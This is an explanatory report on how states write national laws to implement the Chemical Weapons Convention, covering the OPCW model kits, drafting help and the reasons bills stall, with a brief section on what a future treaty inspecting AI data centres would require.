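# Model laws and legislative drafting help for arms control treaties, and what an AI implementing law would need

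## Why an arms control treaty needs a national law

An arms control treaty is an agreement between states to limit or give up certain weapons, and sometimes the materials and equipment used to make them. Some treaties provide for inspections so that each state can check that the others comply. A treaty binds the states that join it, called states parties. But many of the factories that inspectors want to see belong to companies, and a company's duties come from national law. A state therefore needs an implementing law, which turns the state's treaty duties into duties for people and companies.

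The main example is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has been in force since 29 April 1997 and has 193 states parties. It bans chemical weapons, and because many toxic chemicals also have peaceful uses, it subjects ordinary chemical industry to declarations and inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the treaty, and its staff, the Technical Secretariat, include the inspectors. The OPCW says on its website that national measures matter so much for this treaty because the checks are intrusive and cover private chemical enterprises as well as government sites.

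### Direct application and enactment

Yasemin Balci and Sonia Drobysz of VERTIC, a London NGO that helps states write laws to implement arms control treaties, start their course unit *Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Law* (2025) from two rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a state cannot use its national law as an excuse for failing to perform. So if a private plant turns inspectors away in a country with no implementing law, the state has broken the treaty even though the company may not have broken any law.

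Once a country ratifies (formally accepts) a treaty, the treaty's effect in national law depends on the country's legal system. Monist systems treat international and national law as one body, so a judge may be able to apply a ratified treaty directly. Dualist systems treat them as separate, so a treaty has no force in the courts until parliament enacts it.

The difference between monist and dualist legal systems matters less for arms control than one might expect. Balci and Drobysz point out that the CWC requires every state party to enact penal legislation, whatever its legal system. Without such a law, a judge applying the CWC directly would find a duty on the state to prohibit chemical weapons, but no prison term or fine for a person who makes them. The treaty also does not specify which ministry may demand a company's production figures, or which official may order a gate opened. Balci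 and Drobysz compare Germany, which leans monist, with the United Kingdom and the United States, which lean dualist, and all three had to pass laws.

The United States is in between. Its courts can apply some treaties directly ("self-executing" treaties) but not others. *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States* (2013), a guest post on the law blog Opinio Juris, argues that the CWC is not self-executing because it tells each state party to "adopt the necessary measures", which implies that each state must take a further step domestically.

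A British case illustrates what a national law makes possible. In November 2014 a court sent a London graphic designer to prison for three years for acquiring abrin, a deadly toxin from the seeds of the rosary pea. It was the first conviction under the Biological Weapons Act 1974, which implements the treaty against biological weapons in the United Kingdom. The treaty obliges the British state to prevent such acts, but the Act creates the crime and sets its maximum penalty, life imprisonment.

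### Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC's duty to legislate is in Article VII, on national implementation measures. The OPCW's *Article VII* sets out seven paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 opens with the general duty to adopt the necessary measures, which each state does "in accordance with its constitutional processes". Three particular duties follow:

- The state must prohibit natural persons (human beings) and legal persons (companies and other bodies) on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the treaty forbids to states. This includes enacting penal legislation.
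- It must not permit any forbidden activity in a place under its control.
- It must extend its penal legislation to its own nationals wherever they are. This covers natural persons only, so Article VII does not oblige a state to prosecute its companies for what they do in other countries.

Paragraph 2 requires states parties to cooperate and give each other legal assistance. A prosecutor who charges a national over acts committed abroad will probably need witnesses and documents from there. Paragraph 3 gives the highest priority to protecting people's safety and the environment.

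Paragraph 4 requires each state to designate or establish a national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW and with other states parties. Under paragraph 5, the state must inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted. Paragraph 6 requires the state to keep confidential any information the OPCW gives it in confidence, and to use that information only in connection with the treaty. Paragraph 7 is a general promise to cooperate with the OPCW and in particular to assist its Technical Secretariat.

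The duties to declare plants and admit inspectors are in Article VI and the treaty's long Verification Annex, not in the seven paragraphs of Article VII. In *National Implementation Measures*, VERTIC reads the two articles together. On its reading, Article VI obliges states to ensure that toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes on their territory, and therefore to regulate and oversee activities involving them. If a state copied only the crimes from Article VII, its law would ban chemical weapons but provide no way to get an inspector into a plant.

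The OPCW says a national authority may need only one or two people inside an existing ministry where there is little or no chemical industry to declare, while a country with a large industry may need a separate agency. Some national authorities do all the work themselves, and others act as a link between the OPCW and the ministries that hold the powers. The OPCW's *National Implementation Framework* (2019) describes the role as mainly coordination among customs, police, industry and other ministries, and warns that it takes money, staff and knowledge. India's government expected to collect data continuously, and to deadlines, from industrial units all over the country, according to a statement of reasons on the legal database Indian Kanoon. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counts national authorities in 192 of the 193 states parties.

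### From treaty duty to open gate

The United States helped design the CWC and then joined it without a national law in place, so a private American plant making a Schedule 2 chemical in the late 1990s is a useful example. The CWC sorts the chemicals it names into three schedules by the risk of their use in weapons, and Schedule 1 carries the highest risk.

The first duty is to declare the plant. The government owes the OPCW a declaration, but the company has the figures, and without a statute officials can only ask for them. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the treaty's drafters set a gap of at least two years between the opening for signature and entry into force, partly so that states could pass their implementing laws. The treaty opened for signature in January 1993, and states had more than four years before it took effect. But when the United States submitted its initial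 declaration in May 1997, the Arms Control Association, a Washington NGO, reported that commercial plants were missing from it because Congress had not yet approved the law.

In October 1998, Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. According to the preamble to the later *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, on vLex, the Act authorizes the government to require declarations from industry and access for inspections. Our plant still could not declare anything, because it had no official form and no deadline. Levy (1999), in *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control*, reports that the president ordered the agencies in June 1999 to write regulations, and that drafts came out in July. The final rules followed on 30 December. They gave companies until 30 March 2000 to report to the Commerce Department, according to the Arms Control Association's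 *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*. The State Department, as national authority, would then send the declarations to the OPCW.

Once the Technical Secretariat has the declaration, it can choose the plant for inspection. For a Schedule 2 plant, the treaty requires at least 48 hours' notice before the team arrives at the site. The notice goes to the state, so somebody in government must be ready to receive it, call the company and send an escort. If no office has that job, the two days can pass before anyone works out who should act. The inspectors also have to bring their equipment into the country. The treaty gives them privileges and immunities, but customs officers apply customs law and could hold the equipment if there is no matching national provision.

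The company controls the site that the team has come to inspect, and the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches. The Act's third title deals with this, and the table of contents on OMB.report lists separate sections on the authority to inspect, procedures, warrants and prohibited acts. If the law gave no right of entry, a guard who turned the team away would be protecting private property. If it gave the right but no way to get a warrant, an owner who objected could delay the inspection in court. And if it required companies to admit inspectors but set no penalty for refusing, compliance would depend on the company's goodwill.

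Inside the plant, inspectors compare the declaration with the company's records, which are of little use unless the law required the company to keep them. Inspectors may also want to take samples, but Levy notes that the American statute forbids sending them to any laboratory outside the United States, although the treaty provides for off-site analysis at certified laboratories. The statute also lets the president refuse a challenge inspection, one that another state party requests at short notice, on grounds of national security, which Levy finds directly contradicts the treaty. A country can therefore pass an implementing law and still fall short of the treaty if the law restricts inspections that the treaty allows.

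Because of the delay, the OPCW moved some of the American industry inspections it had scheduled for 1999 to other countries, according to the Arms Control Association. Levy reports that European countries hosted close to 60 percent of industry inspections in 1998 and protested. Even after the rules were finished, the Commerce Department planned to host only one OPCW team at a time, citing a shortage of money and staff.

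### Model laws and drafting help

The United States had plenty of lawyers, and Levy blames its delay on a bureaucratic logjam and a lack of focus in the administration. In other countries, the obstacle may be that nobody in the ministry has written a law of this kind before. Balci and Drobysz cite both kinds of cause, listing missing political will and competing priorities in parliament as well as a lack of expertise and resources. In July 2025, 28 years after the treaty entered into force, 27 states parties had still not reported an implementing law to the OPCW.

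Two remedies address the lack of expertise. A model law is a sample text that national drafters can adapt, such as the clauses the OPCW offers. It has no legal force. Drafting help is advice on writing or revising the law, from an international body, another state or an NGO. Balci and Drobysz distinguish organizations that give this advice themselves, such as the OPCW and VERTIC, from brokers that match a state with somebody who can. The experts of the committee that monitors UN Security Council Resolution 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, are brokers. Neither remedy helps much if a government does not want the law or a parliament will not vote on it.

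### AI data centers

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized chips, often many thousands, with the power supply, cooling and network links that let the chips work together on one task. Companies use it to train AI models, which means building them from large amounts of data, and to run finished models for customers. The host state is the state where the data center is located.

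Several parties may share one data center. One company may own the land and the building while another, the operator, runs it day to day. The chips may belong to the operator, to a cloud provider that rents out computing power, or to an investor. The customer who decides what the chips compute may be a fourth company in another country. Governments already have to deal with this. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power. At a chemical plant one company usually knows what is in the tanks, but a data center's operator may know how many chips are running and how much power they draw without knowing what the customer is training.

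As of early December 2026, no AI agreement that sends inspectors into data centers appears to be in force. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed in September on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their presidents agreed in November that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Neither arrangement gives anyone a right to enter a private building. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported that an agreement to found a global AI organization was signed in July, but founding an organization does not by itself give it inspectors. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, leaves oversight to bodies that each party sets up at home.

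Researchers describe inspections under an AI treaty as something still to be developed. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University, which keeps a database of compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, expects that a "future multilateral AI treaty" will need a new inspection model, probably a hybrid of existing ones. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, conclude that the methods for checking AI commitments vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

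If states do conclude such an agreement, it will bind the host state but will not change the duties of the company operating a chip cluster there. A proposal in the online magazine War on the Rocks assumes that national law would require AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large chip clusters to keep tamper-evident records, and that a joint secretariat could request access when the evidence suggested a breach. Every host state would still need to have that law written, and copying the CWC would not be enough. For instance, Article VII's rule on nationals abroad covers only human beings, but the customer whose training run matters most may be a foreign company that has never had an employee on site.

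## What the OPCW's model texts contain

The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) is 22 pages of sample clauses from the Technical Secretariat's legal office, which a ministry can use as a starting point for a chemical weapons law. With the blanks filled in, the clauses would make a complete act for most countries. The kit leaves out the further provisions needed by states that have declared chemical weapons and are destroying them.

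In a legal notice at the front of the kit, the OPCW warns that the clauses are "not meant as model provisions for inclusion in national drafts of legislation". They only illustrate how a national law can carry out the treaty. They are not legal advice, the OPCW accepts no liability for them, and only the treaty and the decisions adopted under it are authoritative. The OPCW is not entirely consistent about this, since its website also offers member states "Model Implementing Legislation". A ministry can still copy a clause, but the state cannot cite the kit as proof that its law satisfies the treaty. To check an adapted text, drafters can use a separate OPCW checklist, *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, which matches each prohibition to the treaty article behind it.

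The clauses have blanks in square brackets. Some only adapt the text to the country, such as its name or the choice between "Act", "Statute" and "Ordinance". Others leave substantive decisions to the country. The drafter has to name the "competent authority", which determines which ministry gets the powers and the work. The offences have blanks for the prison term, the fine and the state of mind that a prosecutor must prove. For the state of mind, the OPCW gives examples from intention down to gross negligence. The clause on destroying an illegal weapons factory breaks off after "at the expense of", so each country must decide who pays.

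### The seven chapters of the 2010 kit

Chapter 1 takes its main definitions from the treaty. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. It counts as a chemical weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the types and quantities held fit that purpose. Chlorine at a waterworks is therefore legal, but it becomes a chemical weapon if someone intends to use it in an attack. The three schedules only list the chemicals that the OPCW monitors, so an unlisted chemical can still be a chemical weapon.

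Chapter 2 sets up the national authority. The competent authority creates it by regulation and must give it the powers and budget to coordinate the work.

Chapter 3, the longest, controls chemicals according to their risk:

- **Schedule 1:** People may acquire, use or trade these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and must declare the activity beforehand. Producers need a licensed facility, though a country may exempt laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine.
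- **Schedule 2:** Companies must declare that they produce, process or consume these chemicals. Trade with states outside the treaty is illegal, with narrow exceptions.
- **Schedule 3:** Companies must declare production. To export to a state outside the treaty, they need a licence, and the receiving government must first certify the end use.
- **Discrete organic chemicals:** This category takes in most carbon compounds that are not on a schedule. Plants that make them must declare their production.

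The chapter goes further than the treaty's wording in places. It requires anyone handling Schedule 1 chemicals to physically secure them against unauthorized people, and the OPCW acknowledges in a footnote that the treaty does not explicitly mention this. In another footnote, the OPCW suggests that traders should report buyers who seem unlikely to need the quantity they order.

Chapter 4 requires companies to admit international inspectors and provides for a search warrant if a company refuses. Under Chapter 5, any chemical weapon found in the country becomes state property, and an officer may seize it without a warrant. If the government has reasonable cause to believe that a building is a chemical weapons factory, it must seize the building and can stop all work there except safety and security work. The chapter also protects confidential business information and lets officials share data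 on chemicals and suspects with foreign governments, provided those governments do the same in return.

Chapter 6 lists the offences, which range from using a chemical weapon to failing to file a declaration. Chapter 7 ends the act with a rule that the act and the treaty prevail over any inconsistent law. This may be one of the riskier rules to copy, because in some countries an ordinary act cannot override the constitution or bind later parliaments.

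### A short act and detailed regulations

The kit divides the law into an act, which parliament passes, and regulations, which a ministry makes under powers in the act. The act would require a company that owns a Schedule 2 plant to make declarations, and the regulations would specify which activities to declare, by what procedure and with what documents. For licences, the OPCW lists eight matters for the regulations to settle, including fees, conditions and the grounds for taking a licence away. It adds that some legal systems allow such regulations only if the act expressly authorizes them, so the kit includes authorizing clauses.

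This lets a ministry change a form or a reporting date without going back to parliament, but the act does little for industry controls until the regulations exist, as the American delay after 1998 showed. The 2010 kit requires the competent authority to make the regulations but sets no deadline.

### The 2014 kit and the initial measures

Much of the 2010 text is of little immediate use to the many states that have no chemical plants to declare. In 2013, states parties agreed on new criteria for judging national laws because they considered the old ones obsolete and ineffective. According to the OPCW, the seven "initial measures" are the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons and no declarable plants.

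In May 2014 the OPCW issued a shorter text, the *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), subtitled "Initial measures". It has 28 articles on ten pages and carries almost the same disclaimer. Its first seven chapters correspond to the seven measures, and the eighth contains final provisions.

| Initial measure | 2014 kit | 2010 kit |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of the treaty's terms | Chapter 1 | Chapter 1 |
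| Controls on scheduled and toxic chemicals, with reports on imports and exports | Chapter 4 | Chapter 3 |
| Prohibited activities | Chapter 3 | Chapters 3 and 6 |
| Penalties | Chapter 6 | Chapter 6 |
| Penal law that reaches nationals abroad | Chapter 7 | Clause in chapter 6 |
| Legal basis for regulations | Chapter 5 | Clauses in chapters 3 and 7 |
| National authority | Chapter 2 | Chapter 2 |

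The shorter kit has no chapter on inspections. Instead, the ministry makes regulations on challenge inspections and confidentiality, and the OPCW lets the drafter choose whether the ministry "shall" make them or "is authorized to". The ministry makes rules on declarations and licences for industry only "should the circumstances require", for instance if a company builds a declarable plant. It must then also ensure by regulation that inspectors can enter.

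Whether a country without a chemical industry should leave so much for later is open to argument. In *Use of the Web Edition of the Manual for National Implementation* (2000), Edward Tanzman of Argonne National Laboratory and Barry Kellman of DePaul University advised such countries to legislate as if they might one day have chemical plants. They reasoned that a chemical firm choosing a location would want to know the rules in advance, so a complete law might attract investment. The 2014 kit gives more weight to getting a basic law passed. That seems reasonable for a country with a small parliament and no chemical plants, but it carries a legal risk. If the constitution allows officials onto private property only under an act of parliament, a regulation may not be enough to give them access.

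The 2014 text also has gaps that a drafter would need to fix. It treats refusing consent to an inspection as obstruction only if there is a search warrant, but it omits the 2010 clause on obtaining one. It bans "any other activity prohibited to a State Party under the Convention", but its list of offences has no penalty that plainly matches that ban. A drafter who copied all 28 articles would copy these gaps too, so the OPCW's disclaimer has some practical importance.

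### Earlier models from the Commonwealth and Argonne

Model texts for the CWC are older than the OPCW. The Commonwealth Secretariat, which serves an association made up largely of former British colonies, published a draft act in June 1994, almost three years before the treaty took effect. The act appeared in *The UN Convention on Chemical Weapons*, a volume of "illustrative model legislation" and explanatory memoranda.

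The draft has four parts, covering preliminary matters, penal provisions, verification and miscellaneous powers. It originated in Australia and, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Explanatory Note on Draft Illustrative Model Legislation*, still applies to places under Australian jurisdiction and to Australians anywhere. Another country would have to replace the references to Australia before using the text.

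The Commonwealth draft puts more into the act itself than the OPCW's 2010 kit does. Eight schedules, C to J, list the information that companies must declare, although the Commonwealth Secretariat notes that regulations could list it instead. But the draft relies on other laws where it can. An existing statute on international organizations would give the OPCW its legal privileges, and customs regulations would restrict exports. The drafters left out provisions on destroying chemical weapons because most countries have no such weapons. They observed that a state does not strictly need a law to create its national authority, but thought the act would probably have to mention the authority anyway. They also left the fines blank, though they expected severe ones and pointed to a $200,000 fine in Australia's biological weapons law.

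Tanzman and Kellman instead built their prototype statute by joining clauses from laws that states had already enacted, and they printed the source beside each clause. For the national authority, a drafter can choose between Finnish wording, which gives the leading role to the foreign ministry, and Peruvian wording, which creates a council of several ministries. A clause that a parliament has passed has at least survived review in one legal system. But Tanzman and Kellman did not write the prototype for any particular country, so they tell users to check it against their own constitution, laws and policies.

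They were also meant to make national laws more consistent, as well as to save drafters work. In 1993, as states began to ratify the treaty, there was concern that each would write its law without regard to the others and that the treaty would work differently from country to country. The first edition of the manual behind the prototype, which delegations received in The Hague that December, was a response to this concern. A common starting text makes such differences less likely, which would also help companies with plants in several countries.

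### One law for one treaty, or for several

All of these texts assume that a country will pass a separate act for the CWC, but VERTIC also helps states that choose another approach. According to its *Legislative assistance to implement the CWC*, VERTIC can help a state amend existing laws, draft a single-issue law, or draft an omnibus law that covers several treaties on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It does this work free of charge, in coordination with the OPCW, either remotely or in the country's capital.

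The choice depends on what the country already has, so VERTIC's lawyers analyze existing law before they draft. VERTIC's *Legislative Analysis Tools* explains that this analysis shows which measures are missing and helps a new law fit with existing ones. VERTIC's *NIM publishes BWC and CWC legislation survey templates* (2021) announced standard templates for the analysis. The CWC template also takes account of related duties under Resolution 1540 and treaties on civil aviation and shipping. A country that uses it may find, for example, that its customs law already covers part of what the CWC requires.

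A separate act lets a company, a judge or the OPCW find most of the rules in one place. Grenada's *Chemical Weapons Act, 2013* has only 28 sections and a schedule. But even a very thorough act does not contain all the rules. Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* has 104 sections and reprints the whole treaty, yet the OPCW's *Legislation Compendium* also lists several other Australian instruments, including the Customs Act of 1901 and regulations on prohibited imports and exports.

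India and South Africa each passed a general law on weapons of mass destruction, according to *National Implementation of Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Law*, a course from the European research consortium EUNPDC. A general law saves parliamentary time and lets one set of offences and export rules serve several treaties. It also fits Resolution 1540, which covers more than chemical weapons.

An omnibus law tends to be weaker on definitions. The OPCW reports that some states cannot fit all of the treaty's definitions into their laws, either because of their drafting style or because the law covers much more than the CWC, as a penal code does. Some solve this with a general rule that treaty terms have the same meaning in national law. Without such a rule, a judge applying a ban on "chemical weapons" would have no test for deciding whether a barrel of chlorine is one.

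South Africa avoids much of this difficulty by having separate regulations for nuclear, chemical and biological items under its general act, so the chemical rules can be as detailed as they need to be. Botswana combines the two approaches differently. Its *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (2018) is by its title a single-treaty law, but the authority it refers to is also responsible for biological, nuclear and radiological weapons.

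An omnibus law probably has few drawbacks for a country with no declarable plants, provided it adopts the treaty's definitions. A country with a large chemical industry will need detailed chemical rules whichever kind of act it passes. Spreading the duties over many existing laws seems the hardest option to maintain. Some states have told the OPCW that they do not have a complete picture of their own laws on the subject, partly because ministries do not always tell the national authority when they change them.

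### When the treaty's lists change

A ban on chemical weapons can stay the same for decades, but a list of chemicals needs updating. If an AI agreement set limits by counting chips, those limits would also need updating, probably sooner.

The CWC has a quick procedure for changing its lists. On 27 November 2019, the Conference of the States Parties, in which all members take part, approved two sets of changes to Schedule 1, which added Novichok nerve agents among other chemicals. The OPCW's Director-General notified governments on 10 December, and the changes took effect for every state party 180 days later, on 7 June 2020. National laws had to catch up, and how much work that took depended on how each law referred to the schedules. The OPCW found at least four ways:

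- **In the act:** The country copies the schedules into an annex to its implementing law. Parliament then has to amend the act, unless the act lets a minister change the annex.
- **In regulations or administrative directives:** The country annexes the schedules to these instead, and a ministry can usually update them itself.
- **In a national control list:** The chemicals appear on a wider list of controlled chemicals or dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. The office that keeps the list has to act, and it may not be the national authority.
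- **By direct reference:** The law points to the schedules in the treaty's own Annex on Chemicals. A change can then take effect without any national step, if the wording and the constitution allow it.

The 2010 kit lets the drafter either refer to the treaty's annex or copy it into the act. If the act refers to the annex, the important clause is the definition of "Convention", which includes amendments that "are, or will become, binding" on the state. If the act copies the annex, the OPCW adds an optional clause that allows changes to the copy by regulation. Grenada's *Chemical Weapons Act, 2013* likewise has a section on amending its schedule.

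The 2014 kit keeps the clause on changes by regulation but drops the definition of "Convention". A country that uses the OPCW's shorter text and refers directly to the treaty would do well to restore that definition. Otherwise, a defendant could argue that the act refers to the schedules as they stood when parliament passed the act.

Automatic updating lets a decision in The Hague change what people may lawfully possess in a member country, and some constitutions may not let parliament hand over that power. Companies also need to be able to find the current list, preferably in their own language. Putting the list in a schedule in the regulations is a reasonable compromise, because a national official still issues and publishes every change but parliament does not have to vote on it.

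By 31 July 2025, more than five years after the changes took effect, 82 of the 193 states parties had either implemented them or needed no amendment, according to the OPCW. Another 12 were in the process of adopting amendments. The remaining 99, just over half, had not acted or had not reported. Of the Western European and other states, 21 were up to date and 6 were among the 99. Of the African states, 13 were up to date and 38 were among the 99.

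The 99 include the 27 states that had reported no implementing law at all, and some of the other 72 may have updated their lists without reporting it. The 82 combine states that amended their laws with states whose laws adjusted automatically. The figures therefore cannot show which of the four methods worked best. They do show that the treaty's 180-day deadline was not enough to get most states to update their laws and report it, even after five years.

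An outdated list does less damage where the law copies the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon. That definition depends on purpose, so making a Novichok agent to kill somebody is a crime even if the agent is not on the national schedule. But a laboratory could make an agent newly added to the treaty's list for research without the licence that the treaty's rules call for, and the government might learn of it only by chance.

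## How a state gets help with drafting its law

A country that wants help with its chemical weapons law has to ask for it. In 2009 the Conference of the States Parties encouraged the Technical Secretariat to provide technical assistance "upon request", and the national authority is the natural office to ask because it already deals with the Secretariat. Parliament may not vote on the draft law until years later, and only the country itself can do most of the work in between.

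### From request to law

According to VERTIC, two offices in the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, the Implementation Support Branch and the Office of the Legal Adviser, help states with their laws. A state's first step is to list the relevant laws it already has, and the OPCW helps with this if asked.

The state then submits a draft law, or one already in force, for review. The reviewers compare each provision with the treaty, check that the text covers all seven initial measures, and send back comments on gaps and inconsistencies. Between August 2024 and July 2025, they reviewed texts from six states and answered questions from two states about their drafts. The work was spread unevenly over the year, with only one draft, from Seychelles, reviewed between September and December 2024, according to the OPCW's *Update on Events Organised by the Technical Secretariat* (2025).

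Written comments do not always settle what to change. In 2020 the OPCW introduced national legislative review forums, in which its experts go through a country's law or draft with the officials responsible for it. Malawi held its forum online on 30 May 2022. Eight delegates attended, from the national authority, the ministries of justice, foreign affairs and defence, and Malawi's mission to the OPCW (OPCW 2022). Getting those ministries into one discussion probably saves several rounds of letters. Three years later, Malawi still had not passed its draft into law.

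Sao Tome and Principe seems to have got further. Five of its delegates attended an online forum on 6 September 2024, after the OPCW had commented on their draft. The session, like a similar one for Namibia, ended with agreement on next steps, including revising the text. By the end of July 2025 the country had sent the OPCW texts of implementing legislation for the first time, and the OPCW listed its law as covering some of the initial measures. The forum may have helped, although the texts could also be older laws that the country had not sent before.

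Once the drafters have filled the gaps, the text goes to the ministries for consultation. The national authority coordinates the consultation, answers questions about the treaty and tries to get the bill onto the legislative agenda. Many offices can be involved. In the Philippines, a member of the House described the chemical weapons bill as a collective effort of the Anti-Terrorism Council, the armed forces, the police and the fire service, according to the Philippine News Agency's *Bill prohibiting chemical weapons gets final House nod*. The bill was also meant to consolidate the country's existing laws on the subject.

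A parliament can take a long time to pass a law even when hardly anyone objects. The House of Representatives passed the Philippine bill on 23 January 2024 with 197 votes in favor, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Proposed Chemical Weapons Prohibition Act hurdles House* (2024). The Manila Bulletin's *Senate OKs bill banning chemical weapons on third, final reading* (2024) reports that the Senate passed its version on 9 December by 22 votes to none, 31 years after the country signed the treaty. The president signed the law on 15 April 2025. In a statement to the OPCW's Executive Council, the Philippines (2025) called it the culmination of "decades of effort".

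Finally, the state reports the law to the OPCW. Since 2003 the Conference has asked states to include the full text, which lets the OPCW check the law itself instead of relying on the government's description.

### Who provides the help

Besides the Technical Secretariat, VERTIC gives free help with drafting. Other states help through the OPCW's Mentorship/Partnership Programme, which pairs an experienced national authority with one that wants to improve. Officials from the two authorities visit each other. In 2024, for example, Kenya's national authority visited India in September and Sri Lanka's visited Malaysia in October.

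Sri Lanka already had a law covering all the initial measures, while Kenya had only a draft. Mentors can teach more than drafting. When the United States mentored the Bahamas, the visitors to Washington included defence, police and customs officers. Their briefings covered legislative drafting, chemical regulation and emergency preparedness, according to the Bahamas Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Bahamas Inter-Ministerial Delegation Pays Visit to DC*. An official from a working national authority can explain how a clause operates in practice, which a lawyer in The Hague may not know. But the mentor's law reflects its own legal system, so the visitors still have to work out which parts would suit theirs.

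Donors pay for some of this help. European Union funding for the OPCW has provided for visits to help individual states with drafting, and for computers, printers and copiers for national authorities that lack them. The equipment was partly an incentive, because the OPCW could make it conditional on the national authority meeting agreed targets.

The Influential Visitors Programme is for politicians and other people who can move a bill forward. Under the OPCW's *Call for Expressions of Interest for the Influential Visitors Programme* (2025), a country qualifies if its implementing law is incomplete or doesn't exist, and it has a complete draft that is ready or nearly ready to be formally tabled. It has to explain what it has already done to promote the bill and what a visit would add. If the OPCW agrees, the country may send one senior official from the national authority and up to four others,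 such as ministers, committee chairs or the head of a chamber of commerce. They spend three days in The Hague at the OPCW's expense, and the OPCW asks them for a road map for getting the bill passed.

| Form of help | What it involves | August 2024 to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative review | Comments on each provision of a law or draft | Texts from six states |
| Legislative review forum | Discussion of the comments with national officials | Two sessions, for Sao Tome and Principe and for Namibia |
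| Influential Visitors Programme | Three days in The Hague for people who can advance a bill | One visit, for four decision makers from the Marshall Islands |
| Mentorship/Partnership Programme | Exchange visits between national authorities | Visits between three pairs of states; five new partnerships under discussion among ten states |

This is a small output given that 63 states still lacked a complete law. The OPCW (2025) reports many more capacity-building activities in 2024, 97 in all for 2,765 experts, but these also include training for customs officers, emergency responders and doctors. Its work is also limited by money. In late 2024 rising costs forced it to adjust some planned events, and it was seeking voluntary contributions to make up the difference. Still, it is not clear that more reviewers would have produced many more laws, because most of the states without a complete law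 already had a text to review.

### Why drafts stall

Of the 27 states that had reported no implementing law by July 2025, 25 had told the OPCW that they had a draft. The OPCW gives mostly political or administrative reasons for the delay. In some countries, other issues are more pressing. Elections bring in new ministers and members of parliament, and somebody has to explain the treaty to them from the beginning. Ministries may disagree, fail to coordinate or not know how the adoption process works. In several countries, staff change so often, and keep such poor records, that nobody follows up on the bill. The OPCW lists a lack of drafting expertise last and attributes it to only "a few countries".

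A bill can easily fall behind schedule, as one did in the Bahamas. In August 2024 a minister of state said that the chemical weapons bill and a nuclear safety bill would be "rolled out hopefully this year", according to a press release distributed by Public (2024). At the end of July 2025 the OPCW still listed the Bahamas as having a draft but no law.

An earlier program that focused on expertise had modest results. From 2012 the OPCW invited legal drafters and national authority staff to The Hague for a week, intending them to leave with a draft law and a plan for adopting it. By August 2019, 48 states had taken part and six had enacted laws, the OPCW (2019) reported, although the most recent participants had had little time to do so. The session that month produced drafts for the Solomon Islands, Tonga and Tuvalu, but almost six years later none of the three had reported a law.

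Legal advice may still be useful. The six countries that did pass laws (Cape Verde, Grenada, Laos, Panama, Paraguay and Uganda) were all on the OPCW's list of states with complete initial measures in 2025, so the advice may have improved the laws even if it could not get them through parliament. States may also rarely lack expertise now because the OPCW and VERTIC have spent years supplying it. Most of the information about why states are late comes from their own governments, and a ministry might prefer to blame an election than to admit that it does not know how to write the law.

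Drafts also go out of date. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have told the OPCW that they have dropped their earlier drafts and will start again. Some of the 25 reported drafts may be inactive, since the OPCW last received an update from Equatorial Guinea in 2007 and from Haiti in 2016. A country whose draft goes out of date may need a drafter twice, and by the second time everyone who worked on the first text may have left.

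Even so, lack of expertise does not seem to be the main obstacle in most of these countries. Andorra, Iceland and San Marino have plenty of lawyers but also had incomplete laws, and the OPCW says the difficulty there is giving the legislation priority. Its newer programs reflect this. In April 2025 it brought together delegates from 23 African states without complete laws and had them role-play answering people who think the law is unnecessary. This seems to suit the reported problem better than another drafting course, but it depends on reaching people who will still be in office when the bill comes up for a vote.

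### The Marshall Islands

The Marshall Islands signed the CWC on 13 January 1993 and ratified it in May 2004, according to the OPCW's *Republic of the Marshall Islands*. The treaty took effect for the country on 18 June 2004, and from that date the country was required to have an implementing law.

Help was available to Pacific island states in their own region early on. The OPCW's *Legal Workshop for National Authorities of Pacific Island States* (2007) lists three days of sessions in Palau, including one on Palau's own legislation. The OPCW's *Sub-Regional Workshop for Pacific Island States on National Implementation of the CWC* (2010) describes a workshop on drafting and finalizing laws that twelve states attended in Fiji in July 2010.

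The OPCW (2019) reported that delegates from the Marshall Islands and the Maldives took the same week-long course in The Hague in March 2019, and that each delegation prepared a draft bill and an action plan with a timeline. By July 2025 the Maldives had a law covering all the initial measures, while the Marshall Islands still had a draft.

That month the Marshall Islands sent a delegation to The Hague under the Influential Visitors Programme. Its three members of parliament discussed the bill with the Technical Secretariat, presented a road map and promised to see the bill through. The parliament, the Nitijela, passed it on 3 October 2025. In November, Pacific countries told the Conference of the States Parties that the Marshall Islands and Samoa had both reported comprehensive laws that year.

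The vote came more than six and a half years after the 2019 draft, but less than three months after the visit. The visit may well have helped, especially since three of the visitors had a vote. But the OPCW chooses countries whose bills are already close to adoption, so some would pass a law soon anyway. We therefore can't tell from one quick success how much the visit helped.

### Borrowed texts and local law

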